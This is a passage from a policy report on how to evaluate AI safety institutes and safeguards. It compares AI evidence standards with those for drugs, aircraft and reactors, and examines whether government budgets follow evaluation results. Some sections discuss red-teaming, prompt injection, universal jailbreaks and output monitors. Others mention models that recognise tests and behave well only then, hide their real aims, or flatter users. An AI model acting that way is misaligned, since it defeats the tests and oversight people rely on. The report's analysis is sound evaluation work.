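The lack of a counterfactual is a serious problem in evaluating both grant funding and AISI's work. Funders pick the most promising proposals, and AISI concentrates on the most capable models, which may be both more dangerous and better defended than the rest.

It is too early to judge the alignment grants because their results take a long time to appear, but that doesn't justify leaving model testing unevaluated. AISI often breaks a safeguard within hours, and OpenAI took a day to fix the two flaws CAISI found, so an evaluator could collect a lot of data on repairs in one year.

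Indirect effects are harder to measure. If Anthropic redesigns its filters because of an AISI attack and a competitor copies the design, AISI has improved a product it may never have tested, but nobody will record that as an AISI result. Research spreads in the same way. An evaluation that counts only direct repairs will miss some of AISI's benefits, though it will also miss cases where companies later abandon an improvement.

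Secrecy adds to these problems. AISI has to withhold some details of its attacks, and OpenAI keeps the full account of its safeguards private because publishing it could help attackers. But an evaluator with security clearance could still examine the dated reports and publish totals, such as the number of serious flaws fixed within 30 days.

AISI's dependence on voluntary access is probably a worse problem. A company can choose which models to hand over, and the companies that cooperate most may be the ones that would have fixed their flaws quickly anyway. AISI also has a reason not to criticise companies publicly, since they could stop cooperating.

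Governments can also interfere with these programmes. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. British officials played down the effect, but Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that the request raised doubts about AISI's future impact. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

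### An evaluation AISI could afford

A feasible study would compare how quickly developers fix flaws in models that AISI has tested and in similar models that it has not tested. A team independent of both AISI and the developers would try a set of, say, 40 attacks on every model on the day of release and again every few weeks, and record how long each attack kept working. It would also try variations on each attack, to detect fixes that block only the original version.

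Time has to be counted from the model's release, because counting from a flaw's discovery would make an untested model full of unknown flaws look perfect.

A simple comparison would still give AISI too much credit, because companies that cooperate with it are likely to be more careful in general. The evaluators could reduce this bias by including flaws of a kind that AISI does not test for. Here is an invented example:

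| Average days until a flaw is fixed | Models AISI tested | Models it did not test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws AISI looks for | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Flaws AISI does not look for | 35 | 50 | 15 |

Companies that work with AISI fix flaws 15 days faster than other companies even when AISI isn't involved, so only the remaining 15 days of the 30-day difference would count as AISI's effect.

This calculation assumes that careful companies are equally careful about every kind of flaw, which is doubtful. AISI's results show that developers defend against biological misuse far more strongly than against most other things. If they would have done so without AISI, the study overstates AISI's effect.

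Other biases would make AISI look less effective than it is. Developers learn from one another and from AISI's publications, so its work would also improve the untested models and narrow the gap between the groups. The evaluators would also have to report any really dangerous flaw immediately instead of waiting to see how long it lasted. That would remove the most serious flaws from the comparison, and AISI may help most with those.

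The events of September 2026 offer a small natural experiment. If the companies complied with the White House's request, three models reached the public without AISI's usual tests for a reason unrelated to how careful their makers were. An evaluator could compare them with GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before release. Three models are too few for firm conclusions. American officials were also planning to test them, so the comparison would show only what AISI's tests added to the American ones.

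Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 would be a worse choice, even though AISI did not test it before release either. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected American organisations could use it, so most attackers could not exploit its flaws.

Trying 40 attacks on six models in four rounds would take 960 tests. If each test took an expert ten hours, the study would need about six people for a year. Ten hours is a generous estimate because much of the retesting could be automated. At the $350,000 per technical employee that IFP estimates for CAISI, the study would cost about £1.6 million, or 2.6% of AISI's planned £60 million for the year. It would measure only how fast companies repair their models and could not show whether fewer people came to harm.

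## What standards of evidence are applied to AI safety measures?

Neither Britain nor the United States requires a regulator to approve an AI model's safeguards before release, and developers usually give weaker evidence that these safeguards work than the makers of drugs or aircraft have to provide for their products. This limits what public programmes can achieve, because they reduce harm only if the resulting filters, training methods and company rules work.

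### What drugs, aircraft, reactors and teaching methods have to show

A company with a new drug usually tests it first on a few dozen people to find out whether it is safe enough to study further. It then treats up to several hundred patients to look for signs of benefit and choose a dose. After that, larger randomised trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator examines the results before the company can sell the drug. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although they all looked promising in the laboratory.

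Medical regulators sometimes accept a surrogate, a measure that stands in for what patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. A placebo-controlled trial then found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on the placebo. AI safety scores are also surrogates, because they stand in for harm that nobody has measured.

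Flight tests alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. Under American and European rules, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to log that many. Engineers therefore calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only when both fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it is 1 in 10 billion per hour. This assumes that the two failures are independent.

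Aviation rules treat software differently from hardware, because a bug causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur. The more dangerous a failure would be, the stricter the design, review and testing procedures programmers must follow. This is probably the closest precedent for AI, but it relies on engineers tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the billions of numbers inside an AI model.

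Operators of British nuclear plants have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. The regulator can refuse to let the plant run. The American regulator also uses a numerical goal of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores, or one per 4,000 years. Many of the world's reactors were old or never had to meet the American goal, but the record is still a reason to check calculated rates against experience.

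Standards of evidence in education are more lenient. Since 2015 American law has sorted school programmes into four tiers by the evidence for them: randomised trials, comparisons of similar groups, statistical correlations, and a well-reasoned case with a study under way. Schools can still use a programme from the bottom tier for many purposes, but the tier shows how weak the evidence is. AI safety measures have no common tiers like these.

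### What AI developers show instead

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent example of the evidence that accompanies a model release. On average, Beam, an open-weight model, refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The company also tested whether Beam would help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and had outside firms attack the model.

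That is a fair amount of testing, but Beam's headline refusal rate of 88.9% is hard to interpret. Reflection AI compares it with the rates of other open-weight models, which doesn't show whether it is good enough. An average across many kinds of harm can also hide a very poor result for one of them. The figure covers only the version of Beam that the company released, with its safeguards still in place.

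The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main guide to the wider evidence. It drew on more than 100 experts, and AISI provided staff for it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that set out which safeguards they will add if a model becomes dangerously capable. Unlike aviation or nuclear rules, these frameworks typically contain no numerical limits on risk, and no standard external audit checks whether companies follow them. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but the definition does not include the probability of such harm that the company will accept.

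### Benchmarks and red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so they are useful for comparing models or checking whether an update has weakened a safeguard. They can also help rule out a danger while models are still weak. METR (2026), a research non-profit, explains that companies could use biology benchmarks in this way until models began to outperform experts on most of them.

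A high score is much harder to interpret. On a test of 322 virology questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Since the novices using AI scored far lower than the models alone, a benchmark can overstate what a novice could do with AI, though the gap may shrink as people get better at using it.

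One successful red-team attack proves that a safeguard can fail. An unsuccessful attempt proves much less, because the next attacker may have more skill, time or access. Red-teaming results are therefore more useful when testers report how hard they tried. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

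Bengio and colleagues chart developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The share of attacks that worked within 10 attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. This is good evidence of progress against known attacks, but it can't show how many real attackers gave up.

### Trials with people

An uplift study compares people who have an AI system with people who don't, to measure how much the system helps them carry out a task. These studies vary a lot, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label specifies neither a study's design nor the direction of the effect.

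*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five harmless tasks modelled on that work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

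The result is reassuring but imprecise. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change it. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as participants without AI to 2.6 times as likely. AI probably helped a little, because its users also did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though this could have been chance, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

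The trial was still useful to decision-makers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts.

The trial also went out of date quickly. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million and says four new leading models came out while it was running. The AI Security Institute found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, which would mean two doublings between the trial and December 2026. Better models could make a large difference to the result, because an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave participants wrong advice, which held the novices back along with their lack of practical skill.

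AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices, some of whom had up to 13 hours for a problem. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assignment was only partly random, since 10 participants alternated between working with and without AI. The two studies are compatible, because AI may help people far more with answering questions than with handling cells. A minister who saw only one of them could easily overestimate or underestimate the risk.

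Both studies mainly measured the danger. The laboratory trial was run with the developers' safety filters switched off, so it provides no evidence on whether the filters work. Zhang and colleagues do report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That finding is worrying, although it relies on the participants' own accounts.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested a model before and after adding safeguards. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. One group had a search engine, another had the AI model, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. The model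 produced some expert-level instructions in all four areas, but only the radiological plans met the researchers' definition of material uplift. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer exceeded the researchers' thresholds.

This before-and-after design is closer to a drug trial than most AI safety evidence is, although Amazon was testing its own model and nobody could check whether the plans would work. Its weakness is the definition of material uplift, which required an improvement to be statistically significant, cover at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. This guards well against false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger, which is usually the worse error in a safety study.

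Medicine handles this problem better. To show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, a company has to rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. If the virus trial had aimed to rule out AI doubling a novice's chance of success, it would have failed, because its confidence interval extends to 2.6 times. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore doesn't rule out dangerous uplift.

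Public bodies can pay for trials like these in biology and in other fields. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, commissioned by AISI, that tested whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks.

### Safety cases, monitoring and incident reports

A safety case for an AI model might claim that the model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could support this with an uplift study showing that the model is not capable enough, or with red-teaming results showing that its filters block dangerous requests and its monitors catch the rest. Writing out the argument makes it easier to see which assumptions matter most. For example, if a filter and a monitor each miss 5% of dangerous requests, together they miss 0.25% if their failures are independent, but 5%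 if the same requests get past both.

The value of a safety case also depends on who decides whether to accept it. At a nuclear plant, an outside regulator decides. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, point out that OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject the internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversaw their decisions.

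Monitoring a model in use gives evidence that no test can, because it involves real users and real attackers. It also gives the total number of requests, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. However, a low count of misuse might mean either that misuse is rare or that the monitor often misses it. Developers could check by adding known harmful requests to the traffic and counting how many the monitor catches. Monitoring doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers, and Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies monitor other models.

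An incident report can prove that a failure happened and help explain how. But the number of reports is a poor measure of risk, partly because it leaves out cases where the victims never learned that AI was involved. Aviation combines confidential reports of near misses with good records of how many hours aircraft fly. California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now cover incident reporting, so the number of known incidents may well rise even if models become safer.

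### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a safeguard passes 1,000 tests in a row. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^1,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

A rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the 1,000 tests are too few to show that. To bring the bound down to one failure in 10 million uses, the safeguard would have to pass about 30 million tests without a failure.

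This guarantee holds only if the tests are a random sample of real uses, which they are not when someone is attacking the model. Attackers keep trying until something works and then use it again. Suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak after the 1,000 tests, and 1% of the 10 million uses involve it. That would cause 100,000 failures, more than three times the supposed maximum. The average failure rate is also the wrong measure when the harm comes from a few determined people. If only 100 uses involved the jailbreak, all 100 attacks would succeed, but the average failure rate would be 1 in 100,000, well within the bound.

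The bound also fails if the model can tell that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing 1,000 tests provides no evidence about how it behaves in real use, and running a million more of the same kind would only make the bound look much tighter. Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by reusing requests from real users, or look inside the model for signs that it has noticed the test.

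Finally, test results apply only to the version of the model the developer tested. Retraining a model can change its behaviour almost anywhere, so it is unclear which earlier results still hold. By contrast, when a manufacturer changes one part of an aircraft, engineers can often work out which other parts the change affects. Even a model update that fixes a dangerous flaw weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Giving the same model new tools also weakens that evidence, because people will use the model for tasks the tests did not cover.

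The calculation is still useful for accidents in ordinary use. If a hospital wants to know how often a particular model gives a wrong dose, it can draw a random sample of real questions and check the answers. It would need to repeat this when the model changes.

### How much support today's safeguards have

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current safeguards are useful but do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. They give one of their best assessments to filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, calling them very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks still get past them. To stop people from retraining a model to do harm, removing dangerous material from its training data can be ten times as effective as adding defences after training, but it may also remove useful knowledge.

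Other measures have weaker support. Methods that try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge are often fragile and can damage its other abilities. People can remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated images. Human supervisors tend to trust AI systems too much, and many decisions happen too fast for them to check. There is little concrete evidence about how well most wider defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work against risks from AI.

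The report also finds limited evidence of how well safeguards perform in varied real-world use, so "very effective" probably means "very effective in tests".

Published research does little to fill this gap. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identified 2,182 as mainly about AI safety. Of these, 93.8% used automated measurements, 1.1% studied people, 0.8% drew on systems in use and 0.4% audited a system. Among papers on AI ethics, 10.5% studied people and 4.8% drew on systems in use, so the low figures for safety papers are not typical of all research on harm from AI.

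Silva aimed to show that the field neglects harm to Black people, and defined safety narrowly, excluding general reliability. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies of people. The count also excludes reports by companies and public institutes, where several of the big uplift studies appeared. But even if the true share of papers studying people were three times as high, it would be only about 3%.

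### Which differences are justified

AI's fast pace of change is a good reason not to copy medicine's timetable, because the results of a five-year trial would apply to a model that few people still used. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. This is sensible for models that a company can restrict or withdraw if a trial goes badly, but much riskier for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The pace of change doesn't explain why companies leave out numerical limits or make the final judgement on their own tests.

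Researchers also apply different standards to different AI safety measures. They test safeguards against misuse most rigorously, with methods that include attacks by outside experts and trials with control groups. This is reasonable because these safeguards face real opponents and have a fairly clear purpose. Good performance on a fixed list of requests alone is weak evidence that a filter works.

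Evidence for alignment training usually consists of automated scores and human ratings. Ratings are a poor guide because people like being agreed with, and Bengio and colleagues note that this training can produce models that flatter their users. Some of the difference in standards is unavoidable, because if a model hid its real aims, a trial with ordinary users probably wouldn't reveal them. But flattery is common and fairly safe to study, so there is little excuse for so few human studies of it. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of a model and check a month later which group had made better decisions.

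Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. It was the largest topic in Silva's count, with 761 papers, but companies have so far made little use of it in their products. Researchers often accept a single working example as evidence for a method. That is fine for early research, much like laboratory work before a drug trial, but it is not enough to justify releasing a model. A better test would be to hide known flaws in several models and see whether teams with the method find more of them than teams without it.

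Because there are so few leading developers to compare, researchers who study governance rules often examine the rules' wording instead of their effects. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework prioritised three areas for testing but did not strictly require any tests. That is a useful warning, but their standard is so strict that perhaps no voluntary company document could meet it. Checking whether companies do what they promised would be more informative. An earlier study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. Auditors could check compliance from test records and release dates without a randomised trial, yet only 13 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about auditing.

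## Do government budgets usually follow evaluation results?

Better evidence about AI safety measures would improve public spending only if the people who set budgets acted on it. Research on other public programmes suggests that evaluation results influence these decisions, but only weakly. In the United States, the president tended to request larger budgets for programmes with good ratings, but the ratings had little visible effect on what Congress enacted. American cities failed to adopt most of the measures they had tested, including many that worked.

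### Grading a thousand federal programmes

The most ambitious American attempt to tie budgets to results was the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which George W. Bush's administration introduced in 2002. Staff at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme and turned the answers into a score out of 100. Half of the score came from the programme's results, and the rest from its purpose and design, planning and management.

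Norcross and Adamson explain in *An Analysis of the Office of Management and Budget's Program Assessment Rating* that a programme was rated "effective" if it scored 85 or more and "ineffective" if it scored below 50. A programme without acceptable measures of its outcomes was rated "results not demonstrated", however well it scored otherwise. Half of the first 234 programmes got this rating.

*How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?* (Heinrich, 2011) reports that OMB had rated 1,017 programmes by January 2009, and that the share without demonstrated results had fallen to 17%. Some of the improvement may have come from agencies getting better at filling in the form. Of the 186 programmes that OMB had reassessed by the fiscal 2008 budget, only six got a worse grade, though agencies chose which programmes to put forward.

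### A ten-point difference in the president's budget

*Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2005) compared the scores with the president's budget requests for fiscal 2005. Every ten extra points were associated with 4 to 5 percentage points more growth in a programme's proposed budget. The average difference between a programme scoring 90 and one scoring 50 was therefore large, at 16 to 19 percentage points. But individual programmes varied widely, and the scores, political factors and other factors together explained only 13 to 27% of the variation in budget changes.

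Politics might explain the link, since officials could give both high scores and more money to programmes they liked. Gilmour and Lewis therefore looked at programmes that OMB had scored two years running. Political support for a programme hardly changes in a year, so if its budget rises with its score, the score is probably affecting the budget. A ten-point rise in score again went with 4 to 5 points more budget growth. This is fairly good evidence, but programmes requested most of the reassessments, and an administration that had come to favour a programme might have raised both its score and its budget.

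The results part of the score mattered less than the purpose part, which covered questions such as whether the programme addressed an existing problem. Among programmes that OMB first scored in the 2005 budget, ten more points for purpose was associated with almost 6 points more budget growth, while ten more points for results made no difference. Gilmour and Lewis suspect that OMB relied on what it could judge, because 40 to 50% of programmes had no adequate measure of results.

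Programme size may also have mattered. Among programmes first scored the year before, a score ten points higher was associated with about 13 percentage points more budget growth for programmes with less than $75 million a year, but less than 1 point more for those with over $500 million. Among newly scored programmes, the gap between small and large programmes was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

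### Congress went its own way

| Rating | President proposed an increase, fiscal 2008 | Congress gave an increase, fiscal 2007 | Congress made a cut, fiscal 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 63% of programmes | 48% | 38% |
| Ineffective | 15% of programmes | 30% | 30% |

These figures come from Norcross and Adamson. Congress was more likely to raise the budget of an effective programme than an ineffective one, but also more likely to cut it. The comparison is rough because the columns cover different years and only about 30 programmes were graded "ineffective". Congress also funded most agencies in 2007 through a stopgap, which left it less room to reward or punish programmes.

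OMB's figures for the following year show a similar pattern. In 2008 Congress gave "ineffective" programmes 4% more money and those with "results not demonstrated" 8% more, according to Government Executive's *Link between programs' funding, performance ratings is tenuous* (2008). The president then proposed cutting the first group by 15% and the second by 5%. Congress had accepted only 29 of the 141 terminations and major cuts he had proposed the year before.

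But those refusals don't prove that Congress was ignoring evidence, because the president often ignored the ratings too. More than 70% of the 358 rated programmes that his 2009 budget would have cut were graded "adequate" or better. One of them, a grant programme for local firefighters, had the top grade and faced a 60% cut.

Studies disagree about whether the budgets Congress enacted followed programmes' results. According to Heinrich, a 2008 study by Blanchard found that programmes with better results scores got more money from Congress, most clearly in fiscal 2006. Heinrich's own study followed 95 health and social programmes from the year before their rating to 2008. It found that neither the ratings nor the quality of the evidence behind them predicted changes in funding, but the attention an agency received from Congress did.

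Heinrich's finding of no effect is weaker than it looks because she measured funding changes in dollars, so a few enormous health programmes could dominate the result. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of one higher grade runs from a loss of about $2.3 billion to a gain of about $0.6 billion, a range that includes effects that would be huge for most programmes. Blanchard covered many more programmes, but a correlation over a few years could also arise because Congress and OMB happened to favour the same ones.

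The strongest evidence that Congress made little use of the ratings comes from its own members and staff. Heinrich cites a review of nearly 7,000 reports of congressional hearings from 2003 to 2008, which found that members rarely applied the ratings to budget decisions. The Center for Effective Government's *Appropriators Agree* (2006) reports that a spokesman for the House Appropriations Committee called PART "an excuse to cut Congress' priorities". House appropriators wrote a clause into one spending bill to stop agencies working on ratings unless the appropriations committees had approved the data and method. The Heritage Foundation's *House Appropriators' PART Prohibition Perpetuates Wasteful Spending* criticised the clause, but the legislators had some reason to object, because the president's staff wrote the questions and rated the answers, and the president then used the ratings to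 argue for his own budget.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

Federal ratings were often based on poor evidence, so perhaps Congress was right to give them little weight. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines a case with much better evidence. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes to letters and emails. A typical trial checked whether a simpler letter got more people to pay an overdue fine. The changes were cheap, and each city had helped design its own and had evidence from its own residents.

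From 2021 onwards, the researchers asked the city departments whether they were using the new version, and in 27% of cases they were. Cities had adopted 30% of the changes with a clear benefit and 25% of those that appeared to have made things worse. They seemed a little more likely to adopt changes with bigger effects, with adoption rising from 17% for the least effective third of the changes to 38% for the most effective third. Each third contains only about 24 trials, so the difference could be due to chance, but the study is also too small to show that effectiveness didn't matter.

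Whether the city already sent the letter or email mattered far more. Cities kept using the tested version after 67% of trials that changed an existing letter or email (14 of 21), but after only 12% of trials that introduced a new one (6 of 52). Researchers and consultants whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict the results had expected a gap of only 11 percentage points.

The gap was about as large within individual cities, so it doesn't just reflect well-run cities both sending more letters and adopting more evidence. Printing costs don't explain it either, because emails showed the same pattern. The researchers attributed it to inertia. Changing the wording of a letter that goes out every month is easy, but sending a new one requires somebody to take on the job permanently. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adopting evidence a priority, and they rated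 stronger evidence among the least useful of the options they were given.

Because of this inertia, the cities improved the outcomes they cared about, such as the share of people paying on time, by an average of only about 0.9 percentage points. The average improvement would have been 2.7 points if every effective change had lasted.

### Officials do listen, up to a point

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. They also rightly valued larger studies more. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points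 more likely to use such letters.

The Brazilian and American results are compatible. The Brazilian experiment compared mayors who had heard about a good idea with mayors who had not. Officials in every American city already knew about their own trial, so that study could only compare cities with stronger results to cities with weaker ones. Learning that a cheap measure exists can change policy even if officials give little weight to how well it works. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the information seemed to have more effect in cities that already sent taxpayers a letter.

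Other experiments have tested how officials interpret numbers. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked about 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events and offices to judge evidence on programmes such as school meals. Participants changed their minds more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse, and they gave too little weight to its uncertainty. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked 192 employees of 22 US federal agencies to value hypothetical programmes. The employees' valuations rose much less than the programmes' impact did. Both studies suggest that a programme with a weak or mildly disappointing evaluation may lose little support. But the participants were not deciding real budgets, and they might be more careful if they were.

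### Two-thirds of Britain's biggest projects lack a good evaluation plan

Ministers can base budgets on evaluation results only if projects are evaluated. The *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025), by the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, examined the 227 projects on the UK government's list of its largest and most complex work. Only 34% had shown that they had a robust evaluation plan. These tended to be the more expensive projects, and they accounted for 45% of the £834 billion total cost.

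This was a big improvement on 2019, when an earlier government review found good impact evaluation plans for only 8% of spending. The comparable figure in the 2025 review is either 37% or 44% of the total cost, because the review gives the cost of projects with robust impact plans as £307 billion in one place and £370 billion in another.

Only 17% of projects had a robust plan to find out whether the benefits were worth the cost. Coverage ranged from 68% in construction and infrastructure to 2% in military equipment. Some of the missing plans may exist, since the Evaluation Task Force could count only what departments sent it. Even a good plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry out the evaluation or use its results.

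The latest update, the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), repeats the earlier coverage figure of 34% and says that several improvements due by March 2026 are unfinished. The next full review is due by March 2028, but it may be hard to compare with the last one because the government cut the central list from 189 projects to about 80 in April 2026, according to NISTA (2026), the body that oversees major projects. The percentage could change a lot simply because weaker or stronger projects have left the list.

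### Why results and money come apart

Budget inertia, which probably helped to keep CAISI small, also limits how much evaluations can influence funding. If officials start from last year's figure, an evaluation result can at most change how much they add or cut. The city trials are the best evidence for this kind of inertia, since officials there faced almost no political opposition and still mostly carried on as before.

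Programmes also have beneficiaries who will lobby to keep them. Suppose a $100 million programme gives $1 million each to 100 companies. Each company has a strong reason to defend it, but the programme costs the average American household less than a dollar, so hardly anyone will lobby against it. Gilmour and Lewis use a similar argument to explain why OMB found it easier to act on the ratings of small programmes. Large ones have more supporters and usually a longer history.

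People may also take evidence more seriously when it supports what they already wanted to do. In the first year of PART, ratings were linked to the president's budget requests for programmes in departments traditionally associated with Democrats, but not for other programmes. Gilmour (2006) also found that the effect of the ratings shrank after controlling for political support. One explanation is that a Republican administration protected the programmes it liked from bad ratings. But the pattern disappeared the following year, so this is only weak evidence of bias.

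Timing is also a problem. Budgets are annual, but OMB planned to reassess each programme only once every five years. British project teams told the Evaluation Task Force that they often started planning an evaluation too late to collect the right data, and that some senior staff saw evaluation as a "luxury". The people who wanted a result may also have left by the time it arrives. In the American cities, adoption was 33% when the official who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% when they had left.

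Finally, many evaluations don't show whether more money would fix a programme's problems or do more good elsewhere, which is what budget-setters need to know. Around 30% of payments under the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages, were made in error, and the tax agency's programme for preventing this was rated poorly. An OMB official told Government Executive that the programme needed more money to fix its management. The administration wanted to close a food-parcel programme that also lacked good results, because other programmes did a similar job. Both decisions may have been right, but a bad rating alone wasn't enough to justify either. About half of the programmes in Heinrich's study provided no evidence of how they compared with similar ones.

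### Who decides matters more than how good the evidence is

The studies differ most clearly in who made the decision. OMB used its own ratings at least a little, but Congress had no part in writing them and mostly didn't trust them. How hard it is to change course also matters, because officials readily changed letters they were already sending but seldom kept sending new ones.

The quality of the evidence explains less, because money doesn't consistently follow results more closely when the evidence is good. The city trials were randomised and still had little influence. Heinrich found that better evidence earned programmes higher ratings, but not more money. Gilmour and Lewis expected OMB to rely less on a programme's stated purpose when the programme had good measures of results, but found this in only one of their two groups. Better evidence might still help, since few of these studies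 could test what happens when a legislature receives a clear, timely result from a source it trusts.

None of the studies covered anything much like an AI testing institute, so applying their findings to a small, new and technical programme is an inference. Such a programme would probably have no good measure of its outcomes at first, and under PART it would have received the rating "results not demonstrated". That rating would not have hurt it much in Congress, and a persuasive purpose might have helped it with OMB. Because the programme would be small, it could gain or lose a larger share of its budget than a big one when officials did act on a rating, and it would have few beneficiaries to defend it.

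A good evaluation would therefore be more likely to change how the programme works than how much money it gets. If it found that one kind of test catches more flaws than another, the programme's managers could easily act on that, because they already run tests. Acting on a finding that the whole programme deserves twice the money would require the agreement of people who did not commission the evaluation and who start from last year's figure. They would be most likely to agree if a senior minister or legislator had asked the question in advance and got the answer before the budget was settled.

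## Which public programmes kept their money despite weak evidence, and why?

Programmes with weak evidence have usually kept their money because somebody valued a benefit that evaluators had not measured, such as a friendly police officer in the classroom or a contract for a shipping company. The evidence was weak in three ways. Good studies found that some programmes had no benefit or even did harm. Other programmes had no usable evidence either way. A third group worked, but auditors found cheaper designs that would have done more.

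AISI and CAISI mostly have no usable evidence on whether they reduce harm, so airport security and cyber security are closer comparisons than the better-known failed programmes in schools and prisons.

### Police officers teaching children to refuse drugs

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) sends police officers into American schools to teach children, mostly aged 10 to 12, how to refuse drugs. Los Angeles police started it in 1983, slightly altering a curriculum that others had written. William Hansen, who worked on the original curriculum, told Youth Today (*A DAREing Rescue*, 2001) that the police had picked a version his team had already overhauled because it wasn't working. But a 1986 study for the Justice Department reported "positive results", and the department gave D.A.R.E. $140,000 to expand across the country.

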